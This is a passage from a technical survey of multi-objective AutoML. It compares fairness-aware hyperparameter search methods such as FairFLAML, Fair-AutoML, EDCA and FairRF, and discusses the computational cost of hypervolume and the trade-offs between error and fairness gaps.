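| Model | Hypervolume | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials | 500 trials |
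|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Validation | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest | Optimistic test | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Random forest | Pessimistic test | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Linear model | Validation | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model | Optimistic test | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| Linear model | Pessimistic test | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.564 |

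The validation hypervolume cannot fall as the search continues, because new configurations never remove any of the area already covered. On the test data, however, the random forest's pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572 between 200 and 500 trials, and both of the linear model's scores also fell.

Under the proposed rule, one method is better than another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. The linear model wins after 50 trials, the random forest wins after 200, and neither wins after 500. Feurer and colleagues also call the result after 100 trials undecided, but by their figures the random forest wins there, since its pessimistic hypervolume is 0.597 and the linear model's optimistic one is 0.580.

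Even after 200 trials, the random forest's front did not dominate some of the linear models, so a user could reasonably choose one of those, depending on their preferences.

#### What the approximation gap leaves open

The experiment covers one small dataset, and Feurer and colleagues leave fairness objectives to future work. The problem is probably worse for fairness. The test set has 200 people. About 60 are women, and about 40 of those women have good credit. If the true positive rate were 0.7 for both sexes, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be almost 0.09.

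The test data are also only a sample, so models can dominate one another on them by chance. The approximation gap would therefore often be above 0 even if the search had not overfitted, and it does not distinguish overfitting from noise in the test set.

Adding runtime as an objective can make the approximation gap smaller without making any estimate more reliable. Apart from timing noise, a model's training time doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it. The fastest model will therefore stay non-dominated on test data, however much its error and fairness gap increase. Researchers should also compare validation and test values for each objective separately to see whether the fairness results hold on test data.

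With a single split of the data, it is unclear whether a disappointing result is typical. Karl and colleagues describe a more reliable approach, outer cross-validation, which repeats the whole search on different splits and averages the test results. Repeating a one-hour search on ten splits takes ten hours of computing.

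## What each added objective costs

A search for the lowest error has to train each configuration and predict the validation rows. A further objective can lengthen that search in four ways:

- The search has to measure the new objective for every configuration.
- The optimiser may need more time to choose the next configuration.
- The front grows, so the search needs more trials to cover it.
- If the search may also apply methods that reduce bias, some configurations take far longer to train.

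### Measuring the objective

DSP, DEO and DFP all come from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each of two groups. The search already produces validation predictions to calculate the error, and one pass through 15,000 of them gives all three gaps with far less computation than fitting a model. Cruz and colleagues could therefore make Hyperband fairness-aware without increasing its training budget. However, calculating the gaps requires each person's protected attribute, which an organisation may not have recorded.

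Training time is just as quick to measure, since it only requires reading a clock. Prediction time takes slightly longer, because a fast model must be timed repeatedly to get a reliable figure. At 63 nanoseconds per prediction, 15,000 rows take about a millisecond, so 100 repeats take about a tenth of a second.

Objectives that measure how a model varies need much more computation. A stability metric like VirnyFlow's compares 50 models trained on different samples, so a search with 200 fits becomes one with 10,000. If each fit takes 2 seconds, training time rises from about 7 minutes to more than 5 hours. Leaving stability out of the search and calculating it only for the models on the final front requires far fewer fits. With ten models on the front, it adds 500.

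### Why hypervolume becomes expensive

With two objectives, hypervolume is the sum of a few strips. With more objectives, each model dominates a box that extends to the reference point, and the boxes overlap in complicated ways, so adding their volumes would count the overlaps more than once.

A simple way to calculate the volume a front dominates is to cut every axis at every model's value and add up the volumes of the cells that at least one model dominates. With N models and m objectives, there are N^m cells, so a front of 20 models needs 400 cells for two objectives, 8,000 for three, 160,000 for four and 3.2 million for five. Better algorithms merge cells into larger boxes, but *RaMMOBO* (Wedenig, Plantosar and Peharz, 2026) notes that the worst-case running time of an exact calculation still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of objectives.

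Calculating one hypervolume at the end of a search is usually feasible. Expected hypervolume improvement is harder to calculate because the optimiser has to estimate the added volume for many candidates before each trial. In the experiments by Wedenig and colleagues, the optimiser typically scored 512 candidates, then refined ten starting points for up to 200 steps each. Each estimate averaged over 128 possible outcomes, so choosing one configuration took up to about 320,000 volume calculations. These calculations can share one partition of the space if the existing results are exact, but noisy results make the front uncertain, and each possible front then needs its own partition.

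Surrogate models add less computation. With four objectives, ParEGO needs only one Gaussian process, while methods such as SMS-EGO, which Karl and colleagues describe, need four.

### Measured times

In 2020, Schmucker and colleagues timed several Bayesian methods on artificial test functions. Random Weights, the simpler version of ParEGO, was about ten times as fast per iteration as PESMO and about 100 times as fast as smsEGO and expected hypervolume improvement. The slower methods usually found better fronts on these functions, but all the methods found similar fronts on Adult and COMPAS, so the extra computation achieved very little there. The methods came from two software libraries, so some of the difference in speed may be due to the code.

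Three papers from 2026 report timings from other fields. None includes fairness as an objective, but the time needed to choose a trial depends on the number of objectives and the size of the Pareto front, not on what the objectives measure.

Motoyama, Yoshimi and colleagues (2026), in *Update of PHYSBO*, describe a Bayesian optimisation library for physics and materials research. They compared three rules:

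- HVPI picks the candidate most likely to increase the hypervolume.
- ParEGO uses randomly weighted scores.
- NDS sorts the results into fronts, as NSGA-II does, and gives a configuration on front r a score of 1/r.

Each search ran 10 random trials and 40 chosen ones from a grid of 10,201 candidates. HVPI's computing time grew exponentially with the number of objectives, while the times for ParEGO and NDS stayed almost constant.

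The two faster rules, NDS and ParEGO, found worse fronts than HVPI on one problem and better fronts on another. On a problem with two objectives and a smooth front, HVPI reached a hypervolume of 0.329, NDS 0.309 and ParEGO 0.180. On a constrained problem with an irregular front, ParEGO reached 976, NDS 971 and HVPI 932, and both NDS and ParEGO took less than half as long as HVPI. Motoyama and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied between runs. ParEGO's poor result on the smooth front may also come from their version of its formula. They maximise the objectives but use the largest weighted objective in the score, where the Chebyshev form would use the smallest. Rewarding a configuration for its best objective pushes the search towards the ends of the front.

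In *BOAT*, Rao, Gonzalez Hernandez and colleagues (2026) searched for antibodies with several desirable properties. qNEHVI, a noise-aware version of expected hypervolume improvement, took seconds per step with two objectives and several minutes with three, more than 100 times as long. qNEHVI had been no better than the version that ignores noise, so they stopped using it. With four objectives, the protein language model that calculated one of them replaced the optimiser as the slowest part of the search.

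Slow choices matter more when trials are short. Suppose a model trains in 10 seconds and the search has an hour. The search completes 327 trials if the optimiser takes 1 second per choice, but only 18 if it takes 3 minutes. For a neural network that trains for two hours, the same 3 minutes would hardly matter.

#### From two objectives to fourteen

Wedenig and colleagues tested problems with 2 to 14 objectives. They found exact partitions of the space intractable with eight or more objectives. One competing method, MOBO-OSD, needed about 20 hours per run with eight objectives and more than 8 hours for a single step with ten. Two others ran out of memory with 14 objectives, even with 110 gigabytes available.

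Their own method, RaMMOBO, replaces the added volume with the volume of a box that always fits inside it. Take the earlier front of models A, B, C, D and F, and a candidate with an error of 0.17 and a DSP of 0.05. The method works as follows:

1. For each model on the front, find the objective on which the candidate beats it by the most. The candidate beats A by 0.13, B by 0.05 and C by 0.04, all on DSP, and D by 0.03 and F by 0.07, both on error.
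2. Take the smallest of these margins, 0.03.
3. Use it as the side of a box, here a square with an area of 0.0009.

The true added area is 0.0012. To make the estimate sensitive to every objective, RaMMOBO repeats the calculation with random weights, which stretch the square into rectangles, and averages their areas. One set of weights gives a rectangle of 0.03 × 0.04, which is exactly the added area. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of objectives and the number of models on the front.

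On a car design problem with nine objectives, RaMMOBO chose its trials about 100 times as fast as qLogNEHVI, a numerically improved version of qNEHVI, which was run with an approximate partition. RaMMOBO also found larger hypervolumes with ten or more objectives. Part of that lead comes from the approximation failing. With 14 objectives, qLogNEHVI found no usable partition in 58% of steps and picked a random candidate instead.

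With few objectives, RaMMOBO had no clear advantage in quality. qLogNEHVI reached the best final hypervolume on a vehicle design problem with three objectives, and the two methods were about equal on a problem with four. There is therefore little reason to avoid hypervolume-based methods when searching over error, one fairness gap and training time, unless the trials are very fast.

### Why the front swells

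Adding an objective also makes it harder for one configuration to dominate another. Suppose a search tries 100 configurations and their ranks on the objectives are independent. The expected number that no other configuration dominates is:

| Objectives | Undominated out of 100 | Undominated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 28 | 76 |
| 5 | 44 | 157 |

The case with two objectives is easy to derive. Sort the configurations by error, from lowest to highest, and assume there are no ties. Only a configuration earlier in the list can dominate the one in position k, since all the later ones have higher errors. The configuration in position k is therefore undominated only if its fairness gap is the smallest of the first k. If error and the gap are independent, each of those k configurations is equally likely to have the smallest gap, so the probability is 1/k. The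 expected number on the front is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

The same argument works for more objectives. With three, the configuration in position k is undominated overall if it is undominated among the first k on the other two objectives. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k configurations are undominated on those two objectives, so the probability for any one of them is that sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for all 100 positions gives an expected total of about 14 undominated configurations.

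Real objectives are rarely independent, so the front can be larger or smaller than the table shows. A second objective adds nothing to the front if it ranks all configurations in the same order as the first, but puts all 100 on it if the order is reversed. Error and a fairness gap often conflict, which makes the front larger, while DSP, DEO and DFP often improve together, which makes it smaller. If all three gaps always ranked configurations in the same order, a search over error and the three gaps would have a front of about 5 configurations instead of 28.

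Because of noise, two fairness gaps that would rank configurations in the same order on unlimited data may rank them differently on a small validation set. Each additional noisy objective gives a poor configuration another chance to reach the Pareto front by luck.

A larger front also makes hypervolume take more computation. The simple grid used to calculate it has 25 cells for two objectives and a front of 5 models, but about 165 million for five objectives and 44 models.

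#### Selection by dominance

NSGA-II and MO-ASHA use spacing only to choose between configurations on the same front, which works well when the first front is small. If 50 of 100 configurations are kept and there are two independent objectives, about 5 configurations are on the first front, so selection depends mostly on dominance. With five objectives, the first front fills about 44 of the 50 places.

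Small groups have the same problem with fewer objectives. Suppose MO-ASHA compares nine configurations and may continue with three. On average, 2.8 of the nine are undominated with two independent objectives, 4.8 with three and 6.4 with four. With four objectives, dominance therefore typically rules out only two or three configurations, and MO-ASHA uses spacing to choose which of the others to train further. Spacing favours unusual configurations, including slow, inaccurate or nearly constant models that are extreme on just one objective.

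Rao and colleagues found that NSGA-II fell further behind Bayesian optimisation as the number of objectives rose from two to four, in line with earlier studies. Their searches evolved protein sequences, so the size of the effect may differ for machine-learning pipelines.

#### More trials to cover the front

A larger front also takes more trials to cover. Suppose a user wants neighbouring models on the front to be about a tenth of each objective's range apart. With two objectives, the front is a curve, and about 10 well-placed models are enough. With three, it is a surface and takes about 100, and with four it takes about 1,000. A search of 200 trials can therefore cover a two-objective front in detail but a four-objective front only sparsely.

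This calculation overstates the need if some objectives rise and fall together. The front also cannot have more dimensions than the number of hyperparameters that affect it. If only regularisation strength affects the results, the front is a curve however many objectives the user adds. Still, an experiment that gives every problem the same number of trials will cover the front less well when there are more objectives. The budget rule in the *carps* benchmark, for example, depends on the number of hyperparameters but not on the number of objectives.

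### When bias mitigation is worth its cost

The searches so far can only find fair models that already exist among ordinary configurations. Adding bias mitigation to the search space gives them more options. Some mitigation methods change the training data, others change how the model trains, and others adjust its predictions afterwards. Adjusting predictions usually adds little runtime, but methods that change training can be very slow.

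In *FairAutoML*, Wu and Wang (2021) ran the AutoML system FLAML normally for four hours on a Portuguese bank's dataset, where the task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. They then ran it for another four hours and trained every configuration twice, once normally and once with exponentiated gradient, which is slow because it trains a model repeatedly on reweighted data. Ordinary tuning of XGBoost found no model with a DSP of at most 0.01, but the search with mitigation easily found such models with acceptable errors.

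Bias mitigation made some trials take 10 to 100 times as long. If an ordinary fit takes 2 seconds and a mitigated one takes 50 times as long, an hour is enough for 1,800 ordinary fits, but only 35 if each is paired with a mitigated fit.

#### FairFLAML: deciding during the search

Wu and Wang therefore built FairFLAML, which treats fairness as a limit and decides before each trial whether to mitigate. Its candidate for mitigation is the most accurate configuration that breaks the fairness limit and that it has not yet mitigated. It mitigates this candidate only if two conditions hold:

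1. Mitigation should find a better fair model at a lower cost than ordinary search would.
2. The candidate's projected error after mitigation must be lower than that of the best fair model so far.

For the first condition, FairFLAML estimates how much computation the next improvement will take, separately for mitigation and for ordinary search. Each estimate depends on how much computation that option has used since its last improvement, how long the previous improvement took and how far its best model is behind the overall best. If mitigation keeps failing, its estimate rises until the system switches to ordinary search, so a poor initial estimate is corrected as the search runs.

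For the second condition, the system adds the average increase in error from earlier mitigations to the candidate's current error. Suppose the best fair model has an error of 0.093 and mitigation has raised error by 0.004 on average. A candidate with an error of 0.090 has a projected error of 0.094, so the system skips it. A candidate with an error of 0.088 has a projected error of 0.092 and passes.

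In some cases, such as when too little of the budget is left, FairFLAML uses a more optimistic projection. To estimate how long a successful mitigation will take, it multiplies the ordinary training time by the average slowdown and divides by the success rate. If an ordinary fit takes 2 seconds, mitigation takes 50 times as long, and half the attempts meet the limit, the estimate is 200 seconds.

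Wu and Wang tested FairFLAML on Adult, COMPAS, the bank data and a medical survey, with limits of 0.05 and 0.01 on two fairness metrics. Each search ran for up to an hour on one processor core, with ten random seeds. In most settings, FairFLAML found fair models with significantly lower errors than ordinary FLAML or FairBO did, especially under the stricter limit. On COMPAS with several model types, ordinary FLAML performed equally well. FairBO did worst, partly because its search does not account for how long a configuration takes to train.

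They also compared FairFLAML with a search that mitigates every configuration and one that treats mitigation as a yes-or-no hyperparameter. With only 300 seconds, FairFLAML clearly found better fair models than either. In the longer searches, the differences in error could be small. The table shows the lowest error of a fair model in one run per dataset:

| Dataset | FairFLAML | Always mitigate | Mitigation as hyperparameter | Ordinary FLAML |
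|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.213 |
| Bank | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| COMPAS | 0.328 | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| Medical survey | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.134 | 0.131 |

The main benefit is reduced computation. The two alternatives used most of their computation on mitigations that produced no better fair model. Leaving mitigation until the end did not solve this. A version that used half its budget on ordinary search and half on mitigation was sensitive to the budget and generally needed a large one.

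These errors come from validation data, and a limit of 0.01 is very strict for a small dataset. Suppose the validation set contains a fifth of the 5,278 people in this version of COMPAS, split equally between two groups, and the model predicts that half of each group will reoffend. The standard error of DSP is about 0.03, three times the limit. Some of the mitigation needed to meet the limit may therefore have removed only chance differences.

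Wu and Wang acknowledge that their decision rule makes little difference if mitigation takes little compute. For example, a search that only adjusts decision thresholds after training can try the adjustment on every model.

#### Fair-AutoML: searching a smaller space

A different system with almost the same name, Fair-AutoML, saves time by pruning the search space. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, built it on Auto-Sklearn to repair an existing model with a fairness problem. It keeps the same type of model and searches for better hyperparameters and preparation steps. The search minimises

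cost = β × gap + (1 − β) × error

The system sets the weight β with the help of a constant classifier, which has no gap. If the original model has accuracy a_1 and gap f_1, and the constant classifier has accuracy a_0, the starting weight is

β = (a_1 − a_0) / (a_1 − a_0 + f_1)

The initial weight β gives the original model and the constant classifier the same cost. For example, if the original model has an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.10, and the constant classifier has an accuracy of 0.76, then β = 0.5 and both have a cost of 0.12. Whenever the search finds a model that beats the constant classifier, it raises β by 0.05 to penalise the gap more heavily. After a set number of failures, it undoes the last increase and keeps β fixed.

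To prune the search space, Nguyen and colleagues first collected 231 datasets that record age, sex or race. For each combination of dataset, protected attribute and model type, they ran ten one-hour searches and kept the ten best pipelines from each. The smaller space defined by these 100 pipelines contains the range of each numerical hyperparameter, excluding outliers, the categorical values that occurred, and the three most common preparation steps.

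When a user supplies a new dataset, the system finds the stored dataset with the most similar number of rows and columns and searches that dataset's smaller search space. The published distance adds the difference in rows to the difference in columns, so a dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 columns is closer to one with 1,000 rows and 400 columns than to one with 1,500 rows and 20 columns. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect when no stored dataset is similar enough.

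The evaluation of Fair-AutoML covered 16 Kaggle models and four fairness metrics, for 64 cases in total. A repair counted as successful if it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than replacing a random selection of the original model's predictions with a constant label. Six existing mitigation methods failed this modest test in 46% of cases on average. Fair-AutoML succeeded in 60 of the 64 cases, compared with 44 for the best existing method and 28 for ordinary Auto-Sklearn.

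The figure of 60 includes every case that at least one of four versions repaired. Each version used a different fairness metric in its cost function. A user who ran all four would need four hours instead of one. But the individual versions repaired between 52 and 59 cases, so even the weakest did better than the existing methods. Some repairs lowered accuracy substantially. On data about Titanic passengers, the four versions reduced a random forest's accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points.

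With the same search time, the version with pruning did better than the version without it in 46 cases and worse in 14. But the preparation takes at least 2,310 hours of search for a single model type, ten for each of the 231 datasets. As with CAML, this makes sense only if many later searches use the results.

### Keeping the cost down

The simplest remedy is to search over fewer objectives. Measuring fairness gaps takes almost no extra compute, so the user can still record all of them for every configuration but optimise only some. A first batch of, say, 50 random configurations can show which objectives are redundant.

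A high correlation across the whole batch is not enough to justify dropping an objective, because gaps that improve together at first can conflict later. A better test is to remove an objective and see which models leave the front. In the earlier example with seven models, removing training time takes only G off the front, but removing DSP takes off D, the fairest model that is still useful, so DSP should stay.

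The user can also turn an objective into a limit. Suppose a search has five independent objectives, the user sets limits on three of them and 40 of the 100 configurations meet those limits. The expected front on the other two objectives has about 4 models, compared with 44 on all five. The optimiser's work also grows slowly as limits are added. In FairBO, the method by Perrone and colleagues, each additional limit needs only one more surrogate and one more probability. Limits on memory or prediction time are natural choices because the application often determines them.

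If the user needs many objectives, a rule for choosing trials that needs less computation can help. Random weights and ParEGO are old but still in use, and Basu and colleagues included both among their baselines in 2025. RaMMOBO is an alternative that stays closer to hypervolume. When training is fast, Hyperband with random weights avoids almost all the computation needed to choose trials.

Random weights have a less obvious drawback, which is that each added objective takes weight away from the others. If the weights are uniformly distributed, the chance that error receives more than half the total weight is 1/2 with two objectives but 1/16 with five. In a search of 80 trials, about 40 would put most of the weight on error with two objectives, and about 5 with five. Karl and colleagues point out that uniform weights do not necessarily spread the results well along the front. The user can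 limit the weights, as in AutoxgboostMC. Someone who wants accurate models with small gaps could cap the weight on runtime at, say, 0.2.

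## What experiments show about the trade-offs

The slope of the Pareto front is the extra error a user has to accept divided by the reduction in the fairness gap. In the recidivism example from Perrone and colleagues, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67 while the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.04. If both configurations were on the front, the slope was about 0.22 points of accuracy lost per point of reduction in the gap. For runtime, the slope is the extra seconds divided by the reduction in the gap. Percentage reductions are a poor substitute, because halving a gap of 0.02 counts as a 50% improvement and cutting a gap of 0.30 to 0.20 counts as only 33%, even though the second reduction is ten times as large.

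A slope is meaningful only between models on the front. In the earlier example with seven models, C has both a lower error and a smaller gap than E, so switching from E to C improves both accuracy and fairness. That gain comes from better tuning and isn't evidence about whether the two conflict. Differences in tuning can bias an experiment's estimate of the trade-off in either direction. A new method can seem to improve fairness with no loss of accuracy if the baseline is badly tuned, and fairness will seem to require a larger loss of accuracy than it does if the fairness-aware search is the weaker one.

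### EDCA: one score on three datasets

Simões and Correia added fairness to EDCA, their evolutionary AutoML system, which also selects rows and columns of the training data. It minimises

score = 0.8 × (nMCC + 1 − TPR) / 2 + 0.2 × (DSP + EO + ABROCA) / 3

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predictions and true outcomes. nMCC = (1 − MCC) / 2 converts it into an error between 0 and 1. EO is the equalised odds gap, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. All three fairness metrics compare the highest and lowest values across intersections of the protected attributes. Simões and Correia chose the weight of 0.8 after preliminary experiments. Each fairness metric therefore has a weight of 0.067, compared with 0.4 for the true positive rate.

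The baseline search minimised the performance part alone and was otherwise identical. The tasks were Adult (with age, race and sex as protected attributes), a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers (sex, education and marital status) and the Portuguese bank's marketing data (age and marital status). Each search had 30 minutes. With 30 random seeds and five folds, that gave 150 models per dataset for each of the two scores, or 450 hours of searching in all. The table gives average test results, with the baseline first:

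| Measure | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 0.45 → 0.43 (−4.2%) | 0.49 → 0.34 (−30.3%) | 0.41 → 0.29 (−28.5%) |
| EO | 0.99 → 0.97 (−1.4%) | 0.91 → 0.68 (−25.6%) | 0.73 → 0.63 (−13.3%) |
| ABROCA | 0.34 → 0.37 (+7.6%) | 0.85 → 0.82 (−3.8%) | 0.33 → 0.34 (+5.1%) |
| MCC | 0.62 → 0.60 (−3.8%) | 0.40 → 0.32 (−20.4%) | 0.50 → 0.44 (−11.8%) |
| TPR | 0.64 → 0.61 (−4.9%) | 0.37 → 0.26 (−28.6%) | 0.48 → 0.39 (−19.0%) |

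In Simões and Correia's experiments, the average model lost more predictive performance than it gained in fairness. The nine fairness changes in their table average a 10.5% improvement, while the six changes in MCC and TPR average a 14.8% loss. When only the best of the five models from each run is kept, the two changes are about the same size, with a 10.0% gain in fairness and a 9.4% loss in performance. Simões and Correia summarise the results as a 14.5% improvement in fairness for a 9.4% loss in performance, but their own figures do not support that comparison.

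The averages also obscure large differences between datasets. On the credit-card and bank data, each 0.01 reduction in DSP came with a loss of about 0.005 in MCC. On Adult the loss was about 0.012, although the search changed little on that dataset. These ratios relate the whole loss to DSP, although the search was also designed to reduce two other gaps.

Results on Adult may have changed so little partly because one of the metrics could hardly move. Five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 30 subgroups. The smallest racial category has about 80 people in a test fold, few of them high earners, spread over six subgroups. A subgroup with a single high earner has a true positive rate of 0 or 1, so the gap between the best and worst subgroups is almost certain to be near 1 regardless of the model.

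On the other two datasets, some of the improvement came from selecting fewer people. The published true positive rates and F1 scores imply that the share of customers flagged by the credit-card models fell from about 12% to about 10%. That alone would reduce DSP by roughly a sixth, which is about half the reduction that Simões and Correia measured.

#### A worse result on its own score

One can also put the test averages back into the fairness-aware score, where lower is better:

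| Search | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.339 | 0.522 | 0.406 |
| Fairness-aware | 0.354 | 0.555 | 0.440 |

On all three datasets, the baseline did better than the fairness-aware search at the latter's own task, although the baseline's search ignored fairness. The same holds for the best models of each run.

The most likely explanation is noise. With such tiny subgroups, the search will often give up real predictive performance to pick models whose small validation gaps were due to chance. Whatever the cause, some of the measured loss probably comes from a poor search rather than a true trade-off.

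ABROCA rose on two of the three datasets even though it was part of the score. Its weight was 0.067, so a rise of 0.03 adds only 0.002 to the score, which a small fall in either of the other gaps can offset. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* that optimising one notion of fairness can violate others. EDCA's results suggest that averaging several notions does not prevent this. Simões and Correia also found that DSP and EO sometimes moved in opposite directions during the credit-card searches.

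#### Less data and simpler models

The fairness-aware pipelines used 35.7% less data than the baseline pipelines, with 34.6% fewer rows and 14.8% fewer columns. They also used logistic regression more often, whereas the baseline mostly chose large ensembles. Both changes should make models faster to train, so fairness and speed may improve together here, but Simões and Correia did not time the models.

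They suggest that selecting data helps fairness by rebalancing it. Their figures give little support to this, because the share of the smallest group for each protected attribute stayed almost exactly the same as in the original data. The search used protected attributes less often on some datasets but still used them often on the credit-card data, so it did not simply learn to drop them. Training on fewer rows also tends to make models less accurate, which could explain some of the lost performance.

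Each search returns a single model, so the experiment provides two points per dataset and does not trace the front between them. Across the individual models, Simões and Correia found no strong correlation between fairness and predictive performance, although the fairest models always predicted poorly. This pattern would be expected if many of the models are well behind the front, where fairness and performance can improve together.

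### FairRF: smaller gaps at the same accuracy

*FairRF* reports the opposite result, with smaller gaps and no general loss of accuracy. Its search, described earlier, tunes a random forest and flips some of the protected attribute values in the training data. NSGA-II maximises accuracy and minimises DSP. The developers repeated each experiment 20 times with new splits of the data, and compared FairRF with ordinary models tuned by grid search. For FairRF, the table gives the average over all models on the front:

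| Dataset and attribute | Random forest: accuracy | Random forest: DSP | FairRF: accuracy | FairRF: DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.841 | 0.102 | 0.855 | 0.073 |
| Adult, sex | 0.841 | 0.191 | 0.856 | 0.164 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.902 | 0.196 | 0.901 | 0.183 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.649 | 0.150 | 0.671 | 0.150 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.649 | 0.170 | 0.668 | 0.088 |
| German Credit, age | 0.754 | 0.128 | 0.756 | 0.058 |
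| German Credit, sex | 0.754 | 0.061 | 0.749 | 0.046 |
| Medical survey, race | 0.859 | 0.094 | 0.858 | 0.066 |

FairRF's accuracy is never more than 0.005 below the ordinary forest's, and its average DSP is 0.104 instead of 0.137. Logistic regression averages 0.169.

However, the ordinary forests look under-tuned. On Adult, the grid search covered the same hyperparameters as FairRF but reached an accuracy of only 0.841, 0.014 less than the average model on FairRF's front. Flipping people's recorded sex or race removes information, so it is unlikely to explain FairRF's higher accuracy. Compared with a better-tuned forest, FairRF would have seemed less able to improve fairness without losing accuracy. It is also unclear which data the search used to score configurations, because the paper says the validation set in one place and the test set in another.

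The medical survey gives clearer evidence. The two kinds of forest are equally accurate, and DSP fell by 0.028, several times the variation between runs. Logistic regression was more accurate than either forest, at 0.865, with a DSP of 0.113. Moving from it to FairRF lowers accuracy by 0.007 and DSP by 0.047, a loss of about 0.15 points of accuracy for each point of DSP removed. Whether FairRF appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends on which model the user starts from.

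The developers also report that FairRF had lower precision, recall and F1 than the ordinary models, which they attribute to the effect of fairness on positive predictions. A simpler explanation is that they calculated FairRF's figures differently from the other models'. In their results, recall equals accuracy exactly for every ordinary model but not for FairRF. The two are always equal when recall is averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. MCC avoids this problem, and FairRF's MCC was significantly better in 56% of comparisons and significantly worse in 12.5%.

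#### Searching the model and the mitigation together

FairRF's search changes the flipping rate and the forest's hyperparameters at the same time. This is sensible because the best tree depth for the original data may not be the best for data with 40% of the sexes flipped, so a user who tunes the forest first and adds the mitigation afterwards can miss the best combination. But the experiment does not show how much the joint search helps. The developers credit the flipping with much of the improvement because FairRF beat ordinary forests, but those forests also had a different objective. A search with the same two objectives and no flipping would separate the two effects. FairRF does not allow a search without flipping, because its minimum flipping rate is 10%.

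The developers also built versions with four other model types. The random forest had the best front by hypervolume in five of the eight tasks, counting one tie, and logistic regression or a support vector machine was best in the other three. This supports searching over the type of model too, as a full AutoML system would.

The search minimised only DSP, but other fairness gaps also shrank. FairRF significantly outperformed the ordinary models on DEO in 66% of comparisons, and on the average of the differences in true and false positive rates in 75%. This is consistent with the idea that fairness metrics improve together while a model still has large avoidable gaps.

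FairRF had mixed results against five dedicated mitigation methods. Its developers pooled all the results and counted how often each method appeared on the joint front. When DSP was the fairness metric, logistic regression with reweighing, which gives some groups more weight in training, appeared most often. When they used the average of the two error-rate differences, the most frequent method was a random forest with a post-processing step that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates. FairRF was consistent, appearing often under all the fairness metrics when accuracy or MCC measured performance. For intersections of two attributes, it did at least as well as FairHOME, an ensemble method, on every combination of metrics.

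### Searching over columns

Changing which columns a model uses can also change its fairness. In *Towards fair machine learning using many-objective feature selection*, Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to choose columns, with model complexity, predictive performance and fairness as objectives. They tested it on 15 fairness datasets against three baselines, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. Their method achieved significantly higher accuracy and also improved statistical parity and equalised odds.

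If accuracy and fairness both rise, the baselines were not on the Pareto front. The experiment therefore shows that the baselines could be improved, but it does not measure how much accuracy must be given up for more fairness once both can no longer improve together. Njoku and colleagues take the consistently high hypervolume as confirmation of a good balance, but hypervolume also depends on the reference point.

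Smaller models are usually faster, so complexity can serve as a rough stand-in for runtime, which brings this work closer than most to a search over accuracy, fairness and time. Njoku's (2026) doctoral thesis extends the approach to as many as fifteen objectives. It also compares filter methods, which judge a set of columns by calculating statistics without training a model, with wrapper methods, which train a model on each set. Filter methods are faster, but wrapper methods lead to better predictions.

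Feature selection may not need a full Pareto front. In *Fair Feature Selection*, Brookhouse and Freitas (2023) compared two genetic algorithms, one based on Pareto dominance and the other on lexicographic ordering, and the lexicographic one performed better overall.

### Combining mitigation methods

Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness‑focused approach to recidivism prediction*, asked whether several mitigation methods work better together. They took two methods for each stage:

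- Before training, reweighing or the disparate impact remover, which edits columns so that they reveal less about group membership.
- During training, exponentiated gradient or adversarial learning, in which a second model tries to guess the protected attribute and the first learns to prevent it.
- After training, equalised odds optimisation or reject option classification, which changes decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group.

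Farayola and colleagues combined bias-reduction methods from two or all three stages and tested them on COMPAS and RisCanvi, a recidivism dataset from Spain. They measured fairness using DSP, DEO, DFP and the ratio of selection rates. They conclude that single methods often fail to reduce bias enough and that combinations are more robust. In an earlier study on COMPAS alone, the same group favoured combining the disparate impact remover with adversarial learning and equalised odds optimisation, which improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy.

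However, some combinations made gaps larger, and results differed between the two datasets. AutoML systems that include mitigation in their search space therefore cannot assume that adding a method will narrow the gaps, and have to measure each combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. With one method per stage, there are 12 ways to combine two stages and 8 ways to combine three.

Farayola and colleagues select the combinations that no other combination dominates. With 20 candidates compared on accuracy and four fairness metrics, about 14 would pass this test by chance if the five measures were independent. The metrics overlap, so the real number should be lower, but passing is still not strong evidence that a combination is good.

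### The case for thresholds alone

Post-processing performed strongly in the FairRF experiments, which is consistent with a much larger study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. In it, Cruz and Hardt (2023) question whether fairness requires a search. They recommend training the most accurate model available and then choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. Cruz had earlier led the work on Fairband, which tunes models to make them fairer.

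Consider a model that scores two groups of equal size, with base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Changing the thresholds moves each group along its own ROC curve:

| Thresholds | A: TPR, FPR | B: TPR, FPR | Error | DEO | DFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slightly different | 0.785, 0.14 | 0.68, 0.08 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.06 |
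| Equal error rates | 0.75, 0.12 | 0.75, 0.12 | 0.166 | 0 | 0 |

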